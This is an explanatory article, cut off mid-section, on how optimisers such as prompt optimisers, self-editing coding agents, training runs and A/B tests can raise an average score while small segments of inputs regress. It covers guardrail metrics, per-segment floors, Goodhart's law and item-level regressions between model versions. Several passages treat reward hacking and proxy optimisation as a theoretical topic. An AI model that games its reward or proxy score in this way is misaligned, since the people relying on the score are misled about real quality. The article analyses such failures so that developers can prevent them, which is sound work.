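# Guardrail Metrics and Per-Segment Floors: How Optimised Systems Trade Away Small Groups of Inputs, and How to Prevent It

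## What is being optimised, and what guardrails and floors are

Developers often change AI systems already in use by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, or changing the program around it. They usually judge each change by a score averaged over many inputs. Because that average can rise while something they care about gets worse, guardrail metrics and per-segment floors set limits on which changes are acceptable. A guardrail metric is a measure, such as cost per answer or response time, that need not improve but must not worsen beyond a stated limit. A per-segment floor is a minimum score that each listed subset of inputs, such as requests in one language, must meet regardless of the average.

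### The common loop

Most methods of improving an AI system propose a changed version, score it, keep it if the score is higher, and repeat. An *optimiser* is whatever runs this cycle. It can be a training run, a program that rewrites prompts, an agent that edits its own code, or a product team running an experiment. The version in use is the *incumbent*, and the proposed replacement is the *candidate*.

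The cycle is easiest to see in prompt optimisation, where the thing that changes is the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each request. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a software-engineering assistant, describes the template that such tools share: an outer loop proposes prompts, scores each on a small labelled batch and keeps the best for the next round. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a well-documented example, which works like this:

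1. GEPA takes an existing prompt from a pool and runs the system on a handful of training tasks.
2. A language model reads the transcripts, scores and feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same tasks. Unless the average score goes up, it drops the revision.
4. If the average does go up, GEPA scores the revision on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.
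5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

A tie in the third step's comparison counts as a rejection, as *AdaGEPA* (2026), a later variant, makes explicit. In the first step, GEPA picks parents according to how many validation tasks each prompt is best at, so a prompt that excels on a few unusual tasks can stay in the pool and have descendants. This keeps the search varied, but it doesn't protect those tasks in the final choice, which depends only on the average score.

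Agrawal and colleagues also write down the general problem, and their formula covers changes to a model's weights (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) as well as changes to its prompts. In simplified notation it reads:

$$(P^*, W^*) = \arg\max_{P,\,W}\ \sum_{t} f(t)\, s(t; P, W)$$

Here P is the prompts, W is the weights, f(t) is the share of tasks that are of type t, and s is the score, between 0 and 1, that the system earns on a task of type t with those prompts and weights. The goal is to find the prompts and weights with the highest average score. Each type of task counts toward that average only in proportion to how often it comes up.

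Training fits the cycle a little more loosely, because a training run mostly adjusts one version instead of proposing many and discarding most of them. At each step, it computes which small change to the weights should raise the average score on a batch of examples, then makes that change. It repeats this many thousands of times, and developers then often keep the saved version that did best on validation data. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes that reward as a stand-in, built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, for an objective that developers cannot observe directly.

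In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the candidate is a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code) that writes its own successor. It studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then scores the new version on coding tasks. Over 80 rounds, with the underlying model unchanged, the score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The rule for keeping a version is looser than in GEPA. Any version that runs and can still edit code enters an archive, and versions with higher scores are more likely to become parents of new versions.

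At least in coding, an agent can also improve without a score inside the loop. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) introduces ELITE, which runs no test tasks during its search. It proposes several changes, inspects the resulting programs for mechanisms that complement or conflict with each other, and builds a compatible subset into one descendant. The developers still needed a benchmark afterwards to find out whether it had improved. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, its score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

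Product teams run the cycle on their users. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to the incumbent or the candidate, record what the users do and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than luck would explain must come from the change. The scoring step is useful here because many ideas fail. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the handbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

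### Targets, limits and the gate

Suppose a support assistant answers customers' messages for a subscription company. Its *primary metric*, the one score the optimiser has to raise, is the share of conversations that end with the customer's problem solved. The value of this metric over all conversations is the *aggregate score*.

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops improving the real goal, from a strong form, in which it makes the real goal worse. The strong form appears when the largest errors in the measure far exceed the real differences in quality, because a hard search then mostly finds the errors. Goodhart's law could affect the support assistant even if graders marked every conversation correctly, because the company wants decent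 service for all its customers and the average is only a proxy for that.

A *guardrail metric* measures something the primary metric leaves out. For the assistant, it might be the cost of a conversation, the delay before an answer, or the share of legitimate requests that the assistant refuses. Before the test, the team sets a *non-inferiority margin*, which is the largest worsening in the guardrail metric that it will tolerate. One side effect can improve while another worsens. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of GEPA on a locally hosted model, Qwen3.8-27B, in which the share of correct answers on a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.8% to 90.4%. Response time fell, but the model used more tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A team that measured efficiency only by speed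 would have missed the increase in token use.

Whether cost or speed is a guardrail depends on what the system is meant to optimise. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an agent that edits its own code to improve cost, speed and benchmark score together, so all three are part of its target.

A *segment* is a defined subset of inputs or users, such as Spanish-language requests or customers who dispute a refund. Some papers call it a group or a slice. A guardrail usually applies to a different quantity from the primary metric, measured across all inputs or users. A *per-segment floor* is normally a minimum for the primary metric within one segment. It can be a fixed number or depend on the incumbent's performance in that segment. A *regression* is a drop in a candidate's performance relative to the incumbent, on a metric or in a segment.

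The *acceptance gate* is the rule for deciding whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. In GEPA's inner loop, the gate is a single comparison of averages. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run A/B tests on an industrial recommender system. Their gate has three possible outcomes: keep, extend or discard. A candidate is kept only if its gain in the primary objective is large enough and statistically significant, and the guardrail checks find no unacceptable damage to other parts of the product. A candidate that trips a guardrail goes to human review and can still be accepted if its gain is large enough.

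### Where guardrails come from

Guardrail metrics came to AI development from online experimentation, where companies had already learned the risks of optimising a single metric. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a change to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening the headline of each advertisement by joining it to the line below. When a developer tried it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

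Revenue alone would have been a bad target, because Bing could also have raised it by filling the page with advertisements. Teams therefore use an *overall evaluation criterion* (OEC), a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. It must be measurable within the week or two that the test lasts, and the team must believe that it drives the long-term goal. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against user-experience measures such as sessions per user.

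An OEC of this kind combines the things a company cares about into one weighted number. Guardrails keep some of those things out of the sum and set limits on them instead. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes how Microsoft uses both. OEC metrics show whether a feature succeeded, and guardrail metrics cover what a team does not want to harm significantly. The standard example is page load time. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, and Microsoft accepts that, but it generally does not allow large slowdowns.

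Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, are less enthusiastic about using a single criterion. They argue that a good one takes long research and wide agreement inside the company, and that a diverse business may need more than one. They add that when the value of a complicated formula changes, experimenters struggle to explain why. At Spotify, where they work, an experiment meant to increase minutes of music played can use minutes of podcasts played as a guardrail, so that the team notices if listeners have just switched from one to the other. They compare this to medical trials, which have efficacy endpoints that should improve and safety endpoints that must not get worse.

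It is harder to establish how often guardrails change a decision. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, a page from the business that markets its testing software, states that teams roll back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect regressions. But according to the same page, that 42% also includes experiments whose success metric simply failed to improve. Guardrails alone must therefore have stopped a smaller share, which the page does not give.

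### Confidence intervals, false alarms and power

A test set and a fortnight of traffic are both samples, so the score measured on either differs from the true score by chance. A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured score that indicates how large that difference might be. If the assistant solves 80 of 100 test conversations, the usual 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. If it solves 8,000 of 10,000, the interval runs from about 79.2% to 80.8%, so a hundred times the data makes the range ten times narrower.

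The "95%" means that if somebody repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. Many people misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate lies inside the one interval they have. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this sort to be widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. For AI benchmarks, the interval itself may also be faulty, because some ways of computing benchmark metrics produce invalid estimates of uncertainty, as researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, cautioned in February 2026.

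A *false alarm* is a test result that indicates a change when there is none. Teams commonly set their threshold to give a false alarm in 5% of tests where nothing has changed, so a team checking twenty unrelated, unchanged metrics should expect one. A false alarm on a guardrail delays a harmless candidate, while one on the primary metric lets a useless candidate through. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing experiment that seemed to improve a key measure of user satisfaction. A result that large had only a 2.9% probability of occurring by luck alone, but when Microsoft reran the test with twice the traffic, it found no significant change.

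Automated loops create many more chances for a candidate to score well by luck, because they try one candidate after another on the same questions. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a page of advice for the model and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set strictly improves. In one run on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it accepted one edit out of 20. The score on the selection set rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but the score on questions the optimiser had never used fell by 3.2 points.

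*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. An experiment on the news site MSN.com showed 0.5% more page views per user, a difference large enough to matter to the business but not statistically significant. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was 7.8% or more, so it could easily have missed a fall of 3%. When a small test finds "no significant change" in a guardrail, that is therefore only weak evidence that the metric has not worsened. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend at least 80% power to detect the smallest change that would matter, for both success metrics and guardrails.

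### The support assistant in numbers

The invented support assistant has four segments of very different sizes, and its developers have two candidates to replace the incumbent. All figures in the table are made up.

| Segment | Share of traffic | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | 70% | 88 | 92 | 90 |
| Technical faults | 20% | 80 | 83 | 82 |
| Refund disputes | 6% | 82 | 80 | 82 |
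| Spanish-language requests | 4% | 84 | 64 | 83 |
| **Average over all traffic** | 100% | **85.9** | **88.4** | **87.6** |

*Invented example: percentage of conversations in which the assistant solves the customer's problem.*

The bottom row is the average success rate, weighted by each segment's share of traffic. For candidate A, that is 0.70 × 92 + 0.20 × 83 + 0.06 × 80 + 0.04 × 64, or 88.4. This is the highest average of the three, so a team that goes by the average will ship candidate A. The assistant's success rate for Spanish-speaking customers will then drop from 84% to 64%.

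## How an average lets an optimiser trade a small segment away

In symbols, the traffic-weighted average in the support assistant's table is

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, s_g$$

where w is the share of segment g and s is its score. If the shares stay fixed, a new version changes the average by the sum of each segment's change times its share. Now let segment 1 improve while segment 2 gets worse by just enough to leave the average where it was. Then

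$$w_1\,\Delta s_1 + w_2\,\Delta s_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{-\Delta s_2}{\Delta s_1} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

The ratio on the right is an exchange rate. For the support assistant, account questions make up 70% of traffic and Spanish-language requests 4%, so one point gained on account questions pays for 70 / 4 = 17.5 points lost on Spanish requests. Candidate A's result breaks down like this:

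| Segment | Change in score | Share | Effect on average | Solved conversations, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | +4 | 70% | +2.80 | +280 |
| Technical faults | +3 | 20% | +0.60 | +60 |
| Refund disputes | −2 | 6% | −0.12 | −12 |
| Spanish-language requests | −20 | 4% | −0.80 | −80 |
| **Total** | | | **+2.48** | **+248** |

*Invented example: candidate A compared with the incumbent.*

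The gain on account questions alone would have offset a 70-point fall in Spanish in the average. With the rest of candidate A's results unchanged, its Spanish success rate could have dropped as low as 46% before the average fell to candidate B's level, and as low as 2% before the average fell to the incumbent's.

If the company cares only about the number of conversations solved, candidate A is the best choice, since it solves 248 more in every 10,000. The trade is a mistake only if the company also cares which customers get help, for example because it has promised every customer a usable service.

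### How optimisers arrive at the trade

Keeping the version with the highest average score favours changes that help common requests, regardless of their effect on rare ones, as long as the average rises. The usual loop can therefore make a small segment worse even though no step is designed to do so.

In training, the same weighting operates at every step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive it for models that grade pupils' written science answers. Training follows the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights alters the average error fastest. That gradient is itself a weighted sum:

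$$\nabla R = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \nabla R_g$$

R is the average error over all n training examples, and R_g is the average error over group g. Each group's error therefore counts toward R in proportion to the group's share of the examples. In this grading data, high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the total, so they had almost no effect on how the model separated high scores from the rest. The model could then learn to treat fluent phrasing as a sign that a pupil knew the science.

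Weighting segments by their share of requests does harm mainly because they usually have to use the same settings. Suppose the assistant hands a conversation to a human whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff. Its confidence scores are too low in Spanish, so the best cutoff is 0.30 for Spanish requests and 0.50 for the other 96%. If the damage in each segment grows with the square of the distance from its best cutoff, the cutoff that minimises average damage is 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.492. That is 0.008 from the best cutoff for the majority and 0.192 from the best cutoff for Spanish requests, which is 24 times as far.

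The same exchange rate of 24, which is 96 divided by 4, applies beyond cutoffs. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024), a paper on running models without exposing users' data, includes a short proof for model weights in general. Once training has settled, the share-weighted gradients of two groups cancel out, so the smaller group must have the larger gradient. With shares of 96% and 4%, some small change to the weights would cut the Spanish error 24 times as fast as it raised the error on everything else. Training doesn't make that change because it wouldn't improve the average.

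Limited model capacity has a similar effect. A model too simple to represent two different patterns fits a compromise between them. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes this in linear regression, where the fitted model moves closer to the majority's pattern as the minority's share of the training data falls. Prompts have limited room too. If a prompt can hold only twenty instructions, an optimiser may drop a line about Spanish refund terms to make room for one that slightly improves answers to thousands of account questions.

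A segment's influence on training also depends on the size of its gradients, so a developer can't assume that a fair share of the data gives a segment a fair share of influence. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained small language models on several tasks at once and sampled every task equally often. Simple arithmetic still produced squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of the other mathematics tasks, which made its pull on the model up to about 5.7 times as strong. It kept this influence after the model had nearly stopped improving at arithmetic. When the researchers instead sampled tasks in proportion to gradient size, the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mathematics tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0%, and its accuracy on the hardest set fell from 41.4% to 34.2%.

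### Losses below the noise

Even a team watching for damage may miss it in the average. The 20-point fall in Spanish lowers the average by only 0.8 points. On a test of 1,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 86% extends about 2.2 points either way, so the drop is well within sampling error. The loss is easier to see in the Spanish segment itself, where the assistant would solve about 26 of roughly 40 conversations, down from 34.

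Repeated measurements of the same system also show that many individual results can change while the total barely does. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a language model acts as judge and picks the better of two answers to each prompt. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compares three runs of one unchanged judging setup, which gave totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two runs. Replacing the judge, GPT-4.1, with Gemini moved the total by only 0.18 points while 38.3% of prompts changed outcome, about half of them more than repeat runs would explain. These changes were scattered over many prompts and did not necessarily harm any segment. But a loss confined to 4% of prompts will not show up in a total that can stay within a point or so while a fifth of the verdicts change.

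### Trade-off or neglect

A segment can do badly because of a trade-off or because of neglect, and the two call for different remedies. In a trade-off, no available version of the system would improve the segment without making results worse elsewhere. In a case of neglect, such a version exists, but the optimiser stopped before finding it because the improvement would raise the average so little.

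Candidate B suggests that most of the Spanish loss is due to neglect. It scores 90 on account questions and keeps Spanish at 83, so the first two points gained on account questions came with almost no loss in Spanish. There may be a version that scores 92 and 83, but nobody has looked for one, so it is unknown whether the next two points require a loss of 19 points in Spanish.

Experiments on image classifiers support the idea that small groups often suffer more from delay than from conflict. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and cut one class from 5,000 images to 50. For about 60 passes through the data, a ResNet-18 model recognised almost none of the images in that class. It needed nearly four times as many passes to reach 90% accuracy on the small class as to reach 90% overall. This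 ratio fell to roughly two when the small class made up about 3% of the data, and at about 8% there was no delay. Larger models caught up sooner. With 50 images in the small class, the smallest model tested took 5.5 times as long to reach 90% on that class as it did overall, while the largest took about 2.5 times as long.

Developers who look only at average accuracy may stop training too early for the minority, because further passes would seem pointless. In a two-class version of the task with a minority of about 3%, overall accuracy passed 99% after about 100 passes, while accuracy on the minority took 140 passes to get that high. However, Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training images themselves, and a network can memorise 50 photographs without getting better at recognising new ones.

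Adding data can also show whether improving results for one group must worsen them for another. Wang and colleagues generated artificial high-scoring answers in the style of English learners and added them to the training set. The model then under-scored able English learners less, and its overall grading performance held up. If the two groups had been in conflict, grading should have become worse for the other pupils. Training methods that give more weight to the group the model handles worst also rely on there being room to improve one group's results without harming the others'.

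Sometimes the average and a small segment improve together. Economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems with several kinds of output. If the assistant's developers repair a faulty tool for looking up accounts, customers in both languages benefit. In training, a small step that improves the average also improves a given segment whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This is probably common early in a project, when most changes fix basic faults, and raising the average is then a reasonable way to help everybody. Conflict tends to appear later, after the easy improvements have run out.

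### Two theories of neglected goals

Economists worked on this problem before AI developers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics expected these teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

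In the model, the worker divides effort between tasks and puts more into a task until the extra pay no longer covers the extra strain. Suppose task 1 is measured and task 2 isn't. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Each B term is the value to the employer of a little more effort on that task. The fraction comes from the worker's costs and is the amount of effort task 2 loses for each unit added to task 1. The employer should therefore pay for measured work at its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the tasks are complements, the fraction is negative and stronger incentives are better. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the tasks are close substitutes and the unmeasured one is essential, the employer does best with a fixed wage and no incentive pay, even when the measure of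 task 1 is perfect.

The fixed wage has no direct equivalent in AI development, because it relies on people doing a certain amount of good work without a bonus, whereas an optimiser without a score has no basis for preferring one version to another. Another of their remedies carries over better, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, so that neither has to divide their attention between the two kinds. A company could similarly run a separate assistant for Spanish requests, though it would then have to pay for and maintain two assistants.

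Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine how bad the outcome gets when an AI system pursues an incomplete objective. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The system optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. In their example, the owners of a content recommendation platform care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the proxy contains only the first two, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. Any other pair leads to the same result in the long run.

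Their first theorem states that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score, so the process would not have settled. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the total loss has no limit.

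Unlike an omitted attribute, a small segment does appear in the score. An omitted attribute has a weight of zero, so the exchange rate is infinite and any gain elsewhere, however small, outweighs any loss. At a weight of 4% the rate is 17.5 or 24, which is steep but finite, so the proof no longer applies. How much this protects the segment depends on the shape of the constraint. Suppose two segments have weights of 0.96 and 0.04, their scores cannot go below zero, and the squares of their scores must add up to at most 100, the same kind of limit as in the content example. The best result is a score of 9.99 for the large segment and 0.42 for the small one. With equal weights, both would get 7.07. If the scores themselves must add up to at most 10, so that a point gained by one segment always takes a point from the other, the best result is 10 and 0, and the small segment loses everything despite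 its positive weight.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, cover both possibilities in a model that builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom. If the first bit of effort on each aspect of quality is extremely productive, every aspect gets some effort. Without that condition, the system can abandon an aspect completely. They also find that an aspect the evaluation measures can still get too little effort if its weight is too low compared with its true value. They describe the distortion as inevitable, but their model assumes that the budget of effort is fixed and that effort on one aspect never helps another, so we can conclude little from it about changes like the repaired lookup tool.

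A low weight can become zero when a prompt optimiser such as GEPA first tries a revision on a handful of tasks. A random batch of three of the assistant's conversations has an 88% chance of containing no Spanish one, and a batch of 50 still has a 13% chance. On those batches, damage to Spanish requests doesn't lower a revision's score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the system must hold every omitted attribute constant while it raises the proxy, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. A guardrail with a margin of zero applies the same logic, and a floor applies it to one segment's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that this is hard to put into practice when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. The list of segments can also be long and partly unknown.

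### When the mix of inputs changes

So far the shares have stayed fixed. When they change, the average can rise even though every segment gets worse. Suppose a system handles easy and hard requests, and easy ones grow from 60% to 80% of the traffic between two measurements:

| | Before: share | Before: score | After: share | After: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 90 | 80% | 89 |
| Hard | 40% | 50 | 20% | 48 |
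| **Average** | | **74.0** | | **80.8** |

*Invented example: both scores fall and the average rises.*

This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It differs from the trade described above, where at least one segment has to improve for the average to rise.

A team can remove the effect by applying the same shares to both versions. With the old shares, the new average is 0.60 × 89 + 0.40 × 48, or 72.6, a fall of 1.4 points. With the new shares, the old average would have been 82, and the fall is 1.2 points. Using the old shares, the apparent gain of 6.8 points combines a 1.4-point loss in performance with an 8.2-point gain from easier traffic. Running both versions on the same test questions also removes the effect, because the mix is then identical.

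A/B tests normally avoid the problem through random assignment, but only while the split between versions stays the same. Companies often start a new version on a small part of their traffic and increase it gradually, in case it is broken. Microsoft's *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* warns that this makes it easy to choose the wrong version. Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) gives an example in which the new version makes no difference. In winter, 10% of visitors see it, and 15% of visitors to either version request a quote. In spring, half of visitors see it, and 30% of visitors to either version request one. If each season has the same number of visitors, the pooled rate is 27.5% for the new version and 20.4% for the old one, only because a larger share of the new version's visitors came in spring. The remedy is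 to compare the versions within each season, then average the seasons using the same weights for both versions.

Researchers also use the name more loosely, for any total that hides losses in its parts. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to language models that developers had adjusted to reduce one kind of bias. A pooled analysis showed no side effects, but a breakdown by context showed worse results for several attributes, including disability.

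Fixed weights correct only for the segments on the list, so a shift towards harder disputes within the refund segment would still distort its score. They can also make the overall score noisy. If Spanish requests are 4% of traffic but only 0.4% of the test set, each Spanish test item has to count ten times to restore the right share, and its random errors count ten times as well. *Representation Matters* (2021) describes the same problem in training, where reweighting gives the correct average error in expectation but an unstable estimate when a group has very few examples.

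Fixed weights don't prevent the original trade either, because candidate A still beats candidate B when the shares are identical, but they do catch a later consequence of it. Suppose half of the Spanish-speaking customers give up on the assistant after candidate A goes live, and nothing else changes. Their share of traffic falls to about 2%, and the average success rate rises from 88.4% to 88.9%.

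## What aggregate scores have hidden in real updates

When an AI company retires a model, its customers have to move their software to a newer one, and many judge whether the move is safe by comparing average benchmark scores. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much can change without showing up in those averages. They tested three successive flagship models from OpenAI, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking each one 900 questions, 50 times per question.

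### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, question by question

The questions came from three public benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its answer. Xu and Wu changed only the model name and kept every other setting the same, as a customer would when switching their software to a new model. They compared upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and from GPT-5.4 straight to Sol.

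They needed 50 tries because these models can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An *item-level regression* is a single test item that the incumbent handles and the candidate fails, or handles reliably less often. Xu and Wu counted a change as reliable if it met two conditions:

1. The change is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two models with the same true success rate would differ by at least as much as these did. Xu and Wu ran it on every item and set the cutoff with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which holds the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.
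2. The success rate moves by at least 20 percentage points. An item that goes from 45 correct answers in 50 to 25 has regressed. A fall from 45 to 40 is too small to count.

They also ran the procedure on data in which no real change could exist. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from both models, randomly split them into two groups of 50 and compared the groups. The procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of 1,000 such splits, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the results below.

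| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
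| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

*Results from Xu and Wu. The remaining items either changed too little to matter or gave no clear answer.*

In every row, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. The average rose in six of the nine comparisons, and in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. The largest gain, 7.3 points on Omni-MATH, came with regressions on 6% of the problems. The highest share of regressions, 8.3%, was on IFBench, where the average rose by only 1.9 points. Falling averages also hid improvements. On the direct path from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the IFBench average fell by 2.0 points while 10.7% of its items got reliably better.

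Some changes also cancelled out over two upgrades. On Omni-MATH, results changed reliably on 23% of problems from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen less disruption than one who took both upgrades.

Running each test once is a poor way to find these regressions. Xu and Wu drew one answer per item from each model and looked for items that went from right to wrong. Across the nine comparisons they found 175, of which only 87, about half, were reliable regressions. The full data contained 202 reliable regressions, so a single run missed more than half of them.

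### The scoring rule and the long tail

Sol's IFBench result depends heavily on how strict the grading is. The benchmark's official checker has a strict version and a loose one, which applies the same checks after cleaning up surface formatting. An answer whose only fault is stray formatting therefore fails the strict version but passes the loose one.

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Out of 15,000 answers, the number that failed both the strict and loose checks went from 4,528 to 4,534, while the number that failed only on formatting went from 771 to 1,352. The upgrade therefore causes more failures when a program reads the output and expects an exact format, but changes very little for a person reading it. A team has to score answers by the standard its own product applies.

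Median token usage also hid a much larger increase among the heaviest requests. On IFBench, median tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the 95th percentile, which only 5% of requests exceed, rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613. Xu and Wu quote OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux publicly admitting that his team had looked at average and median usage before Sol's launch and missed cases where usage was much higher.

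### What scattered losses can and cannot prove

None of this proves that OpenAI's models improved on one segment at the expense of another. The regressions could be spread thinly over every kind of question, and then no identifiable group of users would do badly. Xu and Wu break SuperGPQA down by subject, and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 the benchmark average rose while only medicine and military science fell. Medicine's 3.2-point drop amounts to fewer than two of its 57 questions, and military science had only four questions in total. Xu and Wu did not test these differences for significance.

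The percentages also don't estimate how often regressions occur in ordinary traffic. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often right on some tries and wrong on others, because an item that every model always gets right cannot reveal a change. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark that they rejected, only about 7% of the items they tried gave such mixed results. A product whose requests are mostly easy would probably see fewer regressions.

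Earlier work on image classifiers gives another reason for caution. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the *negative flip*, an item that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and the two account for the whole change in accuracy:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

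Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, ResNet-152, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Both correctly classified 78.3% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Yet they differed on 10.4% of the photographs, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips were evenly split. Replacing the small ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 4.4 points, with a negative flip rate of 4.9%, so about 9.3% of photographs must have gone from wrong to right.

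The 50 tries in Xu and Wu's study rule out luck in sampling answers, but not this kind of luck in training. Some of the regressions in their table may be what any retrained model would show, rather than a trade-off for the model's gains.

Language models behave similarly. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers *fine-tune* a general model, or train it further on their own task, and must repeat the work when a new version comes out. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but the negative flip rate was 10.27%. Negative flips were also more common when the old and new models were close in accuracy, so a flat average does not mean that little has changed.

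Both groups of researchers showed that developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, mainly where the new one would otherwise be wrong or where the old one was right. For the ResNet-50 upgrade, one version of this training cut the negative flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate by about half a point. For Llama 2 on HellaSwag, the training removed about 40% of the negative flips, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. These results concern individual items, so they don't show whether fine-tuning harms particular groups.

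### Where losses do concentrate

The best evidence that an update can disproportionately affect a small group of inputs comes from *compression*, which developers use to make a model cheaper to run. They either *prune* the model, deleting the parts that seem to matter least, or *quantise* it, storing each weight with fewer bits. As with any other candidate, developers usually accept the compressed model if its average score stays about the same.

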